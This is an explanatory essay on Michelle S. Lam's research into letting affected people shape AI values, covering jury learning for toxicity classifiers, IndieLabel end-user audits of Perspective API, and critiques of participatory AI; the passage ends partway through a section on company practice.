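# Michelle S. Lam on letting affected people shape the values of AI systems

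## How models acquire values, and what Lam proposes

Michelle S. Lam is a researcher at Stanford University in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computing systems and how to design systems around their users. With co-authors, she has built tools that let people other than a model's developers influence the model's output on contested questions, such as whether an online comment is toxic. This work bears on pluralistic alignment, which is research on making AI serve people whose values differ without reducing them to one average view. It also bears on participatory AI, which involves the people a system concerns in its design, evaluation or governance.

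The people with the most at stake in a model's judgement are often not its users. A job applicant may never use the software that ranks applications, but the ranking can affect whether they get the job. Affected people are everyone subject to a model's decisions. End users, who use a system without building it, are only some of them.

The thesis that affected people should shape the values of AI systems is an interpretation of several papers Lam co-authored, none of which argues the full case. The papers differ in method and in whom they put in charge. Lam co-authored the paper on jury learning, whose first author is Mitchell Gordon. Jury learning predicts each annotator's label and lets a chosen mix of annotators determine the output. Lam is first author of a later paper on end-user audits, in which people without technical training lead a systematic test of a model.

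### How human judgements enter a model

Supervised learning, the standard way to build a classifier, starts from examples that people have already judged. A practitioner (anyone who builds, configures or writes policy for a model) gathers a set of comments and pays several annotators to label each one according to a written policy. Software then reduces the labels for each comment to a single label, usually the most common. Training adjusts the model to match those single labels as closely as possible. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) ask whose labels the model should learn to emulate, a question this process normally leaves implicit. The answer matters at scale because, by their account, Facebook was already making the vast majority of its moderation decisions through classifiers.

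Majority voting works well where annotators make occasional slips about a question that has a right answer. Suppose five people sort photographs into "dog" and "no dog", and each errs independently on one photograph in ten. The majority goes wrong only when three or more of them err on the same photograph, which happens with probability

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.009,

or less than once in a hundred photographs. The vote has cancelled most of the mistakes.

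Suppose five annotators see a comment that uses a slur as a joke, and three label it acceptable while two label it toxic. The training data include only the majority label, "acceptable", so the split looks the same as a unanimous verdict. If the same two people dissent on a hundred such comments, they supply 200 of the 500 labels, but none of the hundred labels used for training reflects their view. A model that reproduced the majority labels perfectly would score 100% on a test built by the same method, even though it would disagree with all 200 of the two dissenters' labels.

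Keeping the five labels apart does not by itself rescue the minority. Let the model output a probability *p* that the comment is toxic. The usual loss function, meaning the penalty that training tries to minimise, is then

−[2 ln *p* + 3 ln(1 − *p*)] / 5,

which is smallest at *p* = 2/5. The 0.4 does preserve the size of the minority. But a moderation system has to leave the comment up or take it down, and with a cut-off at one half the comment stays up, exactly as it did under the vote. Gordon and colleagues identify both routes to a majority voice: aggregation overrides minority labels before training begins, and a model trained on separate labels still reduces its loss by fitting the opinions of the largest group.

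Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 would protect the two dissenters in this case, but it would also give a veto to every other two-fifths minority, whatever its members objected to. The cut-off doesn't take into account who the dissenters are, and a practitioner might reasonably treat two people whom the slur targets differently from two people who dislike coarse jokes. *Jury Learning* therefore insists that a designer needs to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many people disagree.

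Figures that Gordon and colleagues collect from earlier studies suggest that annotators routinely disagree on contested tasks. In one toxicity dataset, over a third of annotators on average disagreed with any given "toxic" classification, even after an allowance for careless labelling. In a misinformation task, three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the links they examined. Accounting for the labels of non-majority groups lowered one toxicity classifier's ROC AUC from 0.95, measured against aggregated labels, to 0.73. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The researchers chose these tasks because people dispute them, and they acknowledge that majority labels have worked very well for image classification.

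Some of the disagreement may come from vague instructions, and crowdsourcing researchers have tried to reduce it by clarifying the task or having annotators settle their differences among themselves. Gordon and colleagues accept that these methods resolve some disagreement, but argue that much of the rest is irreducible because society disagrees about what counts as harassment, and better instructions will not produce a consensus. The fact-checkers lend this some support, since professional training evidently did not bring them to one answer. How much of the remaining disagreement is about values will vary between datasets.

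Two other remedies solve only part of the problem. Methods from the field of algorithmic fairness typically constrain a model's outcomes. A developer might require the model to remove comments by Black and White users at the same rate, but this doesn't change who decides which comments should be removed. A developer could instead collect a new dataset from the people it wants the model to reflect. This can work if the developer knows in advance whom to ask and can pay for the labels, but Gordon and colleagues point out that practitioners often don't know that anyone disagrees, because they have never modelled the opinions of the people in their data.

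Annotators are paid workers or experts, and they may also have little in common with the people affected by the model's decisions. *Jury Learning* describes an activist whose posts are removed by an AI system. The activist wonders whether the annotators who labeled its training data held different political views, but has no way to find out. Counting the annotators' votes more fairly would help only if at least one of them judged posts as the activist would.

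Chat models, which write text instead of sorting it, also learn from human judgements in other ways. After training a model on a large body of text, a developer commonly asks people to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer then trains the chat model to produce answers with high predicted scores. Developers also write principles for how the model should behave, and either give them to human raters as instructions or have another model grade answers against them. A single preference score can hide a three-to-two split, just as a single label does. Written principles give more of the choice to whoever drafts them, usually company staff.

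### Lam's work and collaborators

Lam works in Stanford's Human-Computer Interaction Group. Her most frequent collaborator is Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer science professor whose publication list includes papers with Lam from 2024, 2025 and 2026. Her other repeat co-authors include Stanford professors James Landay and Jeffrey Hancock and, on later papers, Jeffrey Heer and Diyi Yang. Gordon, a fellow graduate student during the jury and audit projects, is now an assistant professor at MIT. Danaë Metaxa of the University of Pennsylvania worked with them on the audits.

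The notice for Lam's public talk *Just-in-Time Architectures for Specialized AI Interactions*, given at the University of Toronto on 20 February 2026, lists her as a PhD candidate. Whether she has since finished the doctorate is unclear. The Stanford HCI Group's *people* page lists her among PhD and postdoctoral students, but the page may be out of date, because it also lists Chenyan Jia and Tiziano Piccardi, who Bernstein says have left for professorships elsewhere. Bernstein's own list of doctoral alumni does not include her, which is weak evidence that she had not graduated when he last updated it.

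The bibliography *Michelle S. Lam* has 24 entries from 2016 to 2025, with a few papers listed in two versions. The early entries cover crowdsourced work and image editing. From 2022, the titles increasingly concern how people who did not build AI systems can control and test them. Lam's interest in this predates those papers, as Stanford CCSRE's 2021–22 fellowship profile, *Michelle Lam*, shows. It says that as a first-year doctoral student she aimed to find design approaches that "empower everyday users to reshape the design of these systems".

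### Lam's stated aims

Lam made her broadest claim in the abstract of *End-User Auditing and Model Sketching*, a talk at Stanford on 24 October 2022 (Lam, 2022). She wrote that AI-based technology has spread into high-stakes domains, where it can perpetuate bias, embed problematic values or fail. She added that methods for making models fairer or easier to explain may not be enough if a tool was wrong or incomplete from the start. She concluded that improvement requires "a shift in voice and power in technology design".

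The reason Lam gave for the shift limits how far her argument reaches. She holds that every individual has expertise built up from their interests, skills and communities, and that her research should let users apply it "as co-designers of algorithmic systems", raising issues that nobody anticipated and suggesting new solutions. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) opens with the same reasoning, arguing that technical experts can audit only for the hypotheses they think to test, whereas end users witness effects that the experts never encounter. On this argument from knowledge, people should have a voice because they know things that designers do not, so it is enough for that knowledge to reach a designer who takes it seriously. An argument from rights would require more, because it would hold that people deserve a say over decisions that affect them even when they have nothing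 new to report.

Six weeks after the talk, Lam gave an interview for *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. She was more modest about power there than in the talk. She said that experts cannot practically audit on behalf of everyone whom algorithms harm, and that they often have limited awareness of possible harms. She and her colleagues wanted to find out whether people without technical training could establish broad claims about a system's behaviour that were strong enough to convince developers a problem deserved attention. She also wanted developers to decide consciously, early on, how a system would behave in contested areas.

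The people a developer consults may disagree. In the audit study, some participants objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when the writer meant it as an insult, while others wanted it removed altogether. Lam said developers need to understand such differences. She hoped to widen the perspectives developers know about "while still giving them agency to make explicit decisions" about where their system should align. On this view, developers still decide, but hearing from more people makes their choice better informed and harder to hide.

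By February 2026 Lam's emphasis had changed. The Toronto notice describes her work as moving the definition and evaluation of AI objectives closer to when and where end users interact with AI. Lam writes in the abstract that pre-defined systems produce generic results because they are optimised for many possible users and purposes at once. Her remedy includes just-in-time objectives, which are goals that a system infers from a person's recorded activity and uses to tailor its output to that person. She presents the approach as a way to "expand user control". That control goes to end users, and the abstract includes little about people who are judged by a system they don't use.

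### Informing, contesting and deciding

Giving affected people a voice in AI can mean letting them *inform* developers, *contest* a model, or *decide* its values. These are easy to confuse when everyone agrees, but the differences become clear once a developer rejects what people tell it.

In the example of the joke with the slur, the two outvoted annotators might belong to the community the slur targets, and the developer might listen to them but still want to leave the comment up. If affected people should only inform the decision, the developer has met its obligation by listening, and the comment stays. If they should be able to contest the decision, they also need a way to press their objection, such as evidence from many comments and an audience the developer cannot comfortably ignore. The developer may still refuse, but it does so publicly. If affected people should decide, the comment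 comes down even if the developer disagrees.

Lam's statements consistently support the first claim. Her interview with Stanford HAI also supports the second, though she qualified it. She said that end-user audits do not need a company's consent, because a third party could obtain a suitable dataset and host them. The "unfortunate downside" is that the auditors then depend on public pressure for any change. She still thought this was better than sending in an anecdotal complaint that nobody will follow up. Ideally, platforms would invite people from diverse communities to audit an algorithm before release, and the reports would go straight to a developer able to act on them. That arrangement would probably change more systems than a public campaign, but it depends on the developer's invitation, and neither approach obliges anyone to reply.

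Her words support the third claim much less. "Shift in power" and "co-designers" suggest it, but a co-designer shares the work with others who may overrule her, and the interview expressly leaves the final choice with developers. A stronger arrangement already existed in WeBuildAI, a project that Gordon and colleagues cite. In it, stakeholders design models of their own beliefs, and a larger algorithm counts each model as one vote on the group's decision. The three-to-two problem arises here too, because affected people disagree with one another, as the auditors did over the slur. Letting them decide therefore requires a rule for combining their judgements, and somebody has to choose the rule and draw up the list of voters.

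The Toronto abstract avoids this difficulty by changing what people decide about. A researcher can have a system tailor its feedback to her own draft without overriding anyone. A moderation model's single decision about a comment, however, affects the person who posted it, the people who read it and the people it insults. Tailoring that decision to one of them cannot settle whose judgement should prevail.

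## Jury learning: choosing whose judgements count

In jury learning, a practitioner decides whose judgements count by describing who should fill each seat on an imaginary jury, usually of twelve. A seat might go to a woman, for example, or a Black conservative. Software predicts how annotators who fit those descriptions would rate a comment, then combines the predicted ratings into a verdict. Gordon and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, but they intended it for any task where annotators disagree and the dataset records who they are.

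### From a comment to a verdict

The method adapts recommender systems, the software that predicts how a viewer would rate a film. A film service can rely partly on other people's ratings of the same film. Nobody has rated a new comment yet, so a moderation system has to rely on the comment's text and on how each annotator rated similar comments in the past.

The model represents the text, the annotator and the annotator's groups as embeddings, which are lists of numbers adjusted during training so that similar items have similar lists. BERTweet, a language model trained on English-language tweets, produces the text embedding. The group embeddings represent characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation, and let the model use similar people's ratings when an annotator has rated only about twenty comments. The annotator embedding represents how that person differs from others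 in their groups. A neural network combines the embeddings to predict a rating from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

Once the system has predicted every annotator's rating, it fills each jury seat by drawing at random from the people who match that seat's description, then averages the jurors' predicted ratings. Another draw might give a different average, so the system repeats the process for 100 juries and takes the median of their averages as the verdict. The practitioner can also see how far the juries agreed. If 85 of the 100 call a comment toxic, the verdict depends little on which individuals were drawn. Using the median limits the effect of wrong predictions about a few jurors, but Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it helps less when an error affects most of them.

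Averaging gives more weight to jurors who feel strongly. If four jurors rate a comment 3.5 and the other eight rate it 0, the average is about 1.17. That is above 1, the rating for "slightly toxic", so the comment counts as toxic even though two-thirds of the jury saw nothing wrong with it. For yes-or-no labels, the method uses a majority vote instead, and the same four jurors would be outvoted.

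The jury can also change with the topic. In one example, six seats stay fixed while the other six go to women if a post contains "#metoo" and to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". This brings in people who are likely to know more about the subject, but someone has to write the rule, and it would miss an insult aimed at women if the post didn't contain the hashtag.

### Finding the jury that would disagree

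A practitioner may want to know how different the jury would have to be to reverse a decision. Let *p*ₖ be the number of seats that group *k* holds and *s*ₖ the group's predicted rating. The average rating of a twelve-person jury is then

*v*(*p*) = Σ *p*ₖ*s*ₖ / 12,

and the comment counts as toxic if *v*(*p*) > 1. For a comment judged non-toxic, the software looks for the new allocation *p*\* that minimises

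Σ (*p*ₖ − *p*\*ₖ)²,

subject to *v*(*p*\*) > 1, with the new seats still adding up to twelve and no group holding a negative number.

Suppose one group's predicted rating is 1.4 and another's is 0.8. A jury with three members of the first group and nine of the second averages (4.2 + 7.2)/12 = 0.95, so the comment stays up. Moving one seat to the first group raises the average to exactly 1.0, which isn't enough under the formula to change the verdict. Moving a second seat raises it to (7.0 + 5.6)/12 = 1.05, which is enough. However, Gordon and colleagues treated a rating of exactly 1 as toxic when they counted changed decisions in their user study, and under that rule moving one seat would have been enough.

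Squaring the changes also means that the "smallest" change the software finds is often one that spreads the adjustment across several groups. Moving two seats from one group to another gives a total of 2² + 2² = 8, whereas taking one seat from each of two groups and giving one to each of two others gives only 4.

### How accurate the predicted jurors are

Gordon and colleagues used an existing dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. When the ratings were split into toxic and non-toxic at a threshold of 1, annotators disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

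The researchers then predicted individual ratings on 5,000 comments that the model had not been trained on. They measured the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. A standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for everyone, had an MAE of 0.90. A version of the jury model with information about groups but not individuals reduced it to 0.81, and the full model reached 0.61. More than two-thirds of the improvement came from information about individuals. The error fell most for Black annotators, the group for whom the standard classifier did worst, from 1.12 to 0.65. For Asian annotators, it fell from 0.83 to 0.62.

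Errors in predicting individual jurors' ratings partly cancel out across a jury. No comment had twelve ratings, so Gordon and colleagues took 550 comments with ten and treated those ten annotators as the jury. The predicted average was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier's predictions of aggregate labels. That is good, but the error is still larger than the difference between the 0.95 and 1.05 juries in the example above, so a practitioner who finds that changing two seats would reverse a verdict learns mainly that the case is close.

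### What moderators chose

To see what juries people would create, Gordon and colleagues surveyed 18 moderators of online communities, nearly all on Discord. Each moderator read a sample of comments and filled the twelve seats of a jury by specifying jurors' gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries, because two participants had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

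In the original dataset, on average, 74% of the annotators who labelled a comment were White. Compared with that dataset, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors, or roughly three-quarters of the seats, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. Thirteen of the 16 moderators mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness as a reason for their choices. Ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted.

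On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Pairs of annotators disagreed more often about the comments whose classification changed (46.4% of the time) than about the rest (37.2%).

The 13.6% doesn't isolate the effect of the jury's membership, though. The standard classifier differs from the moderators' juries in how it makes predictions as well as in whose views it reflects. A jury that mirrored the original annotators would probably have reversed some of the classifier's decisions too. Comparing the moderators' juries with that jury would have shown how much the choice of jurors mattered.

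The survey also concerned a hypothetical platform, YourPlatform, so the moderators didn't have to defend their juries to users or deal with complaints about the verdicts. Their answers are good evidence that moderators, when asked directly, choose a very different group from the one that happened to label the data, but weaker evidence about what a company would choose when removing more comments might drive users away.

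### A form of steerable pluralism

Gordon later co-authored *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which places jury learning within pluralistic alignment and defines three ways a model can reflect people who disagree. The definitions are easiest to compare on a single case, such as the earlier joke with the slur, which two in five annotators labelled toxic.

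An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives every reasonable answer, so it would explain why some people find the joke toxic and others don't. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a public considers acceptable. Such a model suits a chatbot that gives advice, provided someone can say which answers are reasonable, but a moderator still has to decide whether to remove the joke.

A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. It would call the joke toxic 40% of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey, but a moderation system that worked this way would decide by chance which of two identical comments to remove.

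A *steerably pluralistic* model answers from whatever perspective someone specifies. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can hide differences among the people they describe, and that someone must decide which perspectives to allow.

Jury learning most resembles the steerable form, because the practitioner steers the verdict by changing the jury. The interface also shows the spread of predicted ratings, which is a distributional element, but the final decision reduces that spread to one number.

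Sorensen and colleagues also propose "jury-pluralistic" benchmarks, which build directly on jury learning. These tests score an answer separately for each member of a chosen jury and combine the scores with a welfare function. One family of welfare functions is

*w* = [(1/*n*) Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)),

where *n* is the number of jurors, *u*ᵢ is juror *i*'s score and a higher α gives more weight to the least satisfied jurors. At α = 0 the result is the ordinary average. At α = 1 the geometric mean replaces the formula, and as α grows without limit the result approaches the lowest score.

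Suppose three jurors rate leaving the joke up at 4 and removing it at 2, while two jurors rate leaving it up at 1 and removing it at 3. The average favours leaving it up, by 2.8 to 2.4. The geometric mean narrowly favours removal, by 2.35 to 2.30, and so does comparing each option's lowest rating, by 2 to 1. The same ratings can therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on how they are combined. Jury learning makes the choice of jurors explicit, but the rule for combining their ratings is just as much a choice about whose objections count, and the moderators in the survey had no say in it.

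### What later research says about predicting people

Steering a verdict by choosing jurors works only if the jurors' predicted votes roughly match how the real people would vote. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports modelling individuals but casts doubt on choosing them by demographic characteristics.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators across five tasks, including offensiveness and politeness. Giving the model an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for people whose ratings were in the training data, but giving it a unique identifier for each annotator helped much more. Adding demographics to the identifier made no substantial difference. For people whose ratings were not in the training data, predictions using demographics were barely better than those using the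 text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues then found that demographics had seemed to help mainly with annotators whose combination of characteristics nobody else shared. The model was using the combination to identify individual annotators, and had learned little about how groups such as older women rate comments. This may also explain part of the improvement from 0.90 to 0.81 in *Jury Learning*, where the dataset recorded at least seven characteristics for each annotator. However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which demographics predicted ratings better than identifiers did.

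These results suggest that a practitioner who reserves four seats for Black women may know less about how those jurors will vote than they assume. The results don't make the jury's predicted ratings wrong, because the jurors are known annotators with ratings of their own. Defining seats by opinions might work better. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) reports that short written descriptions of a person's values carry more information about their ratings than demographics do.

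Jury learning is supposed to bring in dissenters, but their judgements may be harder to predict. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods of predicting individual annotators on 46 datasets. The methods did worse on people who disagreed more with everyone else. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the squared error by about 2.5% of the squared range of the scale, or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The methods did not predict people who had supplied more ratings significantly better, so collecting more from each dissenter may not solve the problem. Some of the dissenters may have been careless, and the 15 methods did not include the jury model. But Gordon and colleagues reported that model's accuracy by race, gender and politics, which leaves open how well it predicts someone who is unusual within their own group.

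Asking a language model to answer as a member of a group would be cheaper than using annotators. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tried this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* with 23 models whose weights are publicly available. When they told models trained to follow instructions to judge offensiveness as a Black annotator would, the models' answers moved further from those of real Black annotators. Black annotators rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Telling the models to answer as women raised their ratings by 0.039, although real women's ratings were almost exactly average. These results strengthen the case for jury learning, because its jurors are at least models of people who actually rated comments.

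Richer information about each person may eventually improve the predictions. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) cites a study in which agents built from interviews with 1,052 people reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. But a model can do well across a whole survey, much of which most people answer alike, and still predict poorly who will differ on a particular question, which is the ability a jury on a divisive comment needs. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) measured that ability and found only a modest correlation between simulated and real people, even with detailed personal data.

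### Being predicted is not taking part

Even if the predictions were perfect, the jurors would not have taken part in the decision. The jurors are annotators who rated a batch of comments for a study of how views of toxicity vary. They don't see the new comment, hear from the person who posted it or argue with each other, and they can't change their minds. Gordon and colleagues accept this limit. They borrow from real juries only the idea of a group that votes and some process for selecting it, and leave out deliberation.

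The annotators may not even have been asked the question that the verdict is used to answer. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) points out that annotators are seldom told what their labels are for, and that this can affect how they label. In an experiment it cites, people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. Someone who rated a comment "slightly toxic" might likewise have objected to deleting it.

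A predicted jury could also be used in place of consultation. A company could announce that half its jury was Black, for example, without speaking to any Black users. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), drawing on *The illusion of artificial inclusion* by Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), warns that research on simulated users can create an illusion of human involvement while silencing the people concerned.

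Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, distinguish *subjects*, whose behaviour others observe and model, from *participants*, who help to shape the process. They argue that communities should help decide whose behaviour to model and what to measure before anyone builds a simulation, and should have a formal opportunity to contest its results. They are writing about public policy, but by their standard the annotators in jury learning are subjects. So are the people whose comments the system classifies, unless the practitioner invites them to help shape the process.

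Gordon and colleagues hold that practitioners are responsible for deciding explicitly whose voices a classifier reflects, and they admit that a practitioner could exclude a relevant group or choose racist jurors. They want organisations to publish the composition of their juries and let anyone try alternatives. They also suggest that stakeholders could challenge a jury, much as a lawyer in an American court can make a *Batson* challenge when the other side removes a juror for a prohibited reason such as race.

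Publishing the jury would help the activist who wonders whose political views led to a post being removed. The comparison with *Batson* is less reassuring, because in court a judge rules on the challenge and both sides must accept the ruling. Jury learning has no equivalent of the judge, so a company could publish its jury and keep it unchanged despite many objections.

Gordon and colleagues also reply that they model individuals, not groups, so the system doesn't assume that all women or all conservatives think alike. The interface shows how much members of a group differ, but the verdict reflects those differences much less, because averaging over random draws tends to cancel them. Across 100 juries, the median will usually be close to the average of the groups' mean ratings, weighted by each group's number of seats. Gordon and colleagues recognise that reducing a group to one decision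 can still mislead, and they rely on the interface to warn the practitioner.

The strongest argument for the method is that no real jury could consider every comment on a large platform, so a classifier will make most decisions anyway. A chosen, visible jury is easier to question than annotators whom nobody chose with the decision in mind. Predicting a jury's judgements is better than using majority-vote labels, but it would be a loss if it replaced a conversation with users that would otherwise have taken place.

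Gordon and colleagues give an invented example in which the founder of a news-sharing network invites members of her community to try out different juries and agree on one. They test it privately, then use its predictions to decide which comments human moderators should see first. This would give affected people real influence over the system, but the example assumes that they reach agreement. In the survey, each moderator composed a jury alone, so Gordon and colleagues did not have to decide what happens when people disagree about which jury to use.

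## End-user audits: letting non-experts test a model

In an end-user audit, someone without technical training chooses what to investigate, examines a model's output and writes a report on what it gets wrong. This gives people a more active part than a predicted jury, in which software predicts how annotators would vote on a comment they never see. Specialists usually run such tests, but Lam and colleagues argue that specialists can miss harms that users notice.

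In a well-known example from 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic image crop tended to focus on white faces and on women. Lam, Pan and colleagues write in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* that Twitter had apparently tested the model for racial and gender bias before release and found none.

A user needs little training to notice that a classifier seems to handle a topic badly, but proving it takes a lot of evidence. If the user complains that the classifier misjudged one comment, a developer can reply that every classifier makes mistakes. To show that the problem extends across the topic, the user might have to label thousands of the classifier's outputs. Lam and her co-authors built IndieLabel, a web tool, to reduce that work.

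### How an audit works

IndieLabel tests Perspective API, a service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how toxic a text is. Publishers such as *The New York Times* and *El País* have used the scores to send comments to a human reviewer, label them or reject them automatically. These publishers are Perspective's direct customers, but most of the people whose comments it scores had no part in choosing it.

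The auditor first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole range, with extra comments near the borderline, where a small difference of opinion changes whether a comment counts as toxic. Much as in jury learning, a model then uses other annotators' individual labels to predict how the auditor would rate thousands more comments. Training takes about 30 seconds.

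Next, the auditor picks a topic from a menu or creates one from a list of words. The tool charts the comments on that topic and highlights those where Perspective's label differs from the one predicted for the auditor. The auditor reads them, selects examples and adds notes explaining why each is or isn't toxic. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour and produces a report for the developer.

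Stanford HAI reports that Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) showed that just 20 ratings are sufficient, but the code they released as *IndieLabel* requires the auditor to label at least 40 comments before it trains a model.

The accuracy of the predictions matters a lot when the auditor and Perspective agree about most comments. Suppose they disagree about 50 comments in 1,000, and the tool predicts the auditor's toxic-or-not verdict correctly 90% of the time, both where they agree and where they disagree. The tool finds 45 of the 50 real disagreements, but it also flags 95 of the 950 comments on which they agree. Only 45 of the 140 flagged comments, about a third, are real disagreements, and the auditor has to read all 140 to find the ones that belong in a report. That is still far better than searching by hand, since 140 comments picked at random would contain about seven disagreements.

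A conventional test counts how often a model's output differs from labels the developer has collected. IndieLabel uses the auditor's own judgements as the right answers instead. Lam told Stanford HAI that people often take the model as the gold standard and ask what a user thinks of it, whereas her team was "taking the user as a point of reference".

This changes what counts as an error. A disagreement shows that Perspective scores a comment differently than this person would, but not which of them should change. A user who thought racial slurs were harmless could run the same audit and produce a long list of comments that Perspective "over-flags". The auditor's written reasons are therefore essential, because the chart alone doesn't show whether a user thinks slurs are harmless or belongs to a community that has reclaimed one.

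### What the auditors found

Lam and her co-authors asked 17 people without technical backgrounds to audit Perspective. The released code includes a fixed audit and a free-form audit. Participants ran the fixed audit with a model of their own opinions and with a model based on a group they selected.

Participants found faults that experts had already documented, such as Perspective rating text as more toxic when it named a racial or gender identity or used wording typical of African American English. Participants also reported that it missed veiled hate, which perpetuates a stigma without openly abusive language, and over-flagged slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed. Some found that it over-flagged discussion of sensitive subjects such as sexual assault.

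It is less clear how new these findings were. Stanford HAI says nobody had flagged some of the problems before, but the paper's abstract describes them as "previously underreported", which is safer. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2021 that had already found excessive moderation of reclaimed slurs. The audits are stronger evidence that ordinary people can reach experts' conclusions from their own experience than that they can find problems that experts cannot.

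Some of the faults would also be hard to repair. Perspective scores a short text without information about who wrote it, who it was aimed at or what came before. A reclaimed slur and the same words used as an attack therefore receive the same score. Retraining the model on better labels could change that score, but distinguishing the two uses would require information that Perspective doesn't accept.

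Other reports would conflict. Participants disagreed over a slur for people with an intellectual disability, and each side could produce a well-supported report, but no single platform-wide rule would satisfy both. IndieLabel can show a developer both positions but has no procedure for choosing between them.

### Public release and the end of Perspective API

Lam later released IndieLabel with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), which collects reports of flaws in AI systems. Anyone could use the tool through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and applications, and submit a report to ARVA's AI Vulnerability Database. A complaint recorded there is less likely to be lost than one sent to customer support, but ARVA has no authority to change Google's model.

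Perspective API was still running in early December 2026, but its last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and it offers no direct help with moving to another.

No published evidence links an IndieLabel report to a change in Perspective, and such a link would be hard for an outsider to establish. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing changelogs or letting users keep a fixed version. When researchers ran the same prompts through a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, but nobody outside Jigsaw could tell whether complaints had influenced these changes. At least one problem the auditors raised seems to have persisted. A 2025 study that Hartmann and colleagues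 cite found that Perspective still systematically missed implicit hate.

Closing Perspective will not undo its effects, because several AI developers used it to remove "toxic" text from their language models' training data. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this disproportionately removed African American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs, and made the models worse at understanding the communities concerned. This affects members of those communities, including the many who will never have used a site that ran Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers can keep studying its faults after it closes.

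### Whether preferences stay put

An end-user audit records a person's judgements in a single sitting. If those judgements change with exposure, a developer who follows them may be following what the person is used to. Lam's next audit project, on online advertising, produced some evidence about this.

Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Audits*, argue that an audit should study how users respond to an algorithm as well as what the algorithm does. They built Intervenr, a browser-based platform, and used it for two weeks with 244 paid volunteers to test the premise that personalised advertisements work better. In the first week, the platform recorded every advertisement participants received in their browsers. In the second, it paired participants at random and replaced all of each person's advertisements with the ones meant for their partner.

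Swapping targeted advertisements within pairs of users kept the overall supply the same and broke only the match between advertisement and person. Replacing them with arbitrary advertisements would have changed their quality as well as their fit. The researchers measured outcomes that matter to users (their interest in the advertisements and whether they felt represented by them) and to advertisers (views, clicks and recognition). They collected over 500,000 advertisements in total.

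Targeted advertisements performed better. But participants began to get used to their partner's advertisements within a week, so the researchers suspected that repeated exposure explains some of the success usually credited to personalisation.

This is awkward for anyone who wants AI to follow people's stated preferences. Users might stop objecting to a new moderation system because they have got used to it, even if it hasn't improved. Someone who has put up with abuse for years might rate it as mild. The experiment doesn't establish either effect, since coming to like an advertisement is very different from changing one's mind about a slur. But it does give auditors a good reason to ask the same people again after a few weeks, which IndieLabel's half-hour session doesn't do.

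### The objection from power

More fundamentally, critics of participatory AI worry that people can take part in a project without gaining any control over it. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn against "participation-washing" and community involvement that exploits people or extracts value from them. They point out that machine learning already depends on mass participation in the form of labelling work. They distinguish participation as work and as consultation from participation as justice, which involves lasting relationships and a real share of power. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues accept that participation can empower people, but they warn that organisations can co-opt it, and they ask who its main beneficiaries should be.

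When a company hosts an audit, volunteers give it test cases and explanations that it would otherwise have to pay for. The company can then advertise that it consulted the community, even if it changes nothing. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, note that the people best able to recognise a harm often belong to the groups it targets, so auditing exposes them to it again. They compare the possible psychological effects to those that content moderators suffer.

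Lam points out that a third party can host an audit without the company's consent. This answers part of the objection, because the company then can't choose the auditors, restrict the topics or keep the report to itself. But the auditors still do the work and depend on public pressure. They also need access to the system. Jigsaw granted access to Perspective on application, using criteria that Hartmann and colleagues call opaque, and it could end outside testing by shutting down the service.

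### What companies do with user audits

Deng and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on how companies respond to user audits. They interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had tried involving users in testing their AI products, and worked with 11 of them on designs for an ideal audit report and process.

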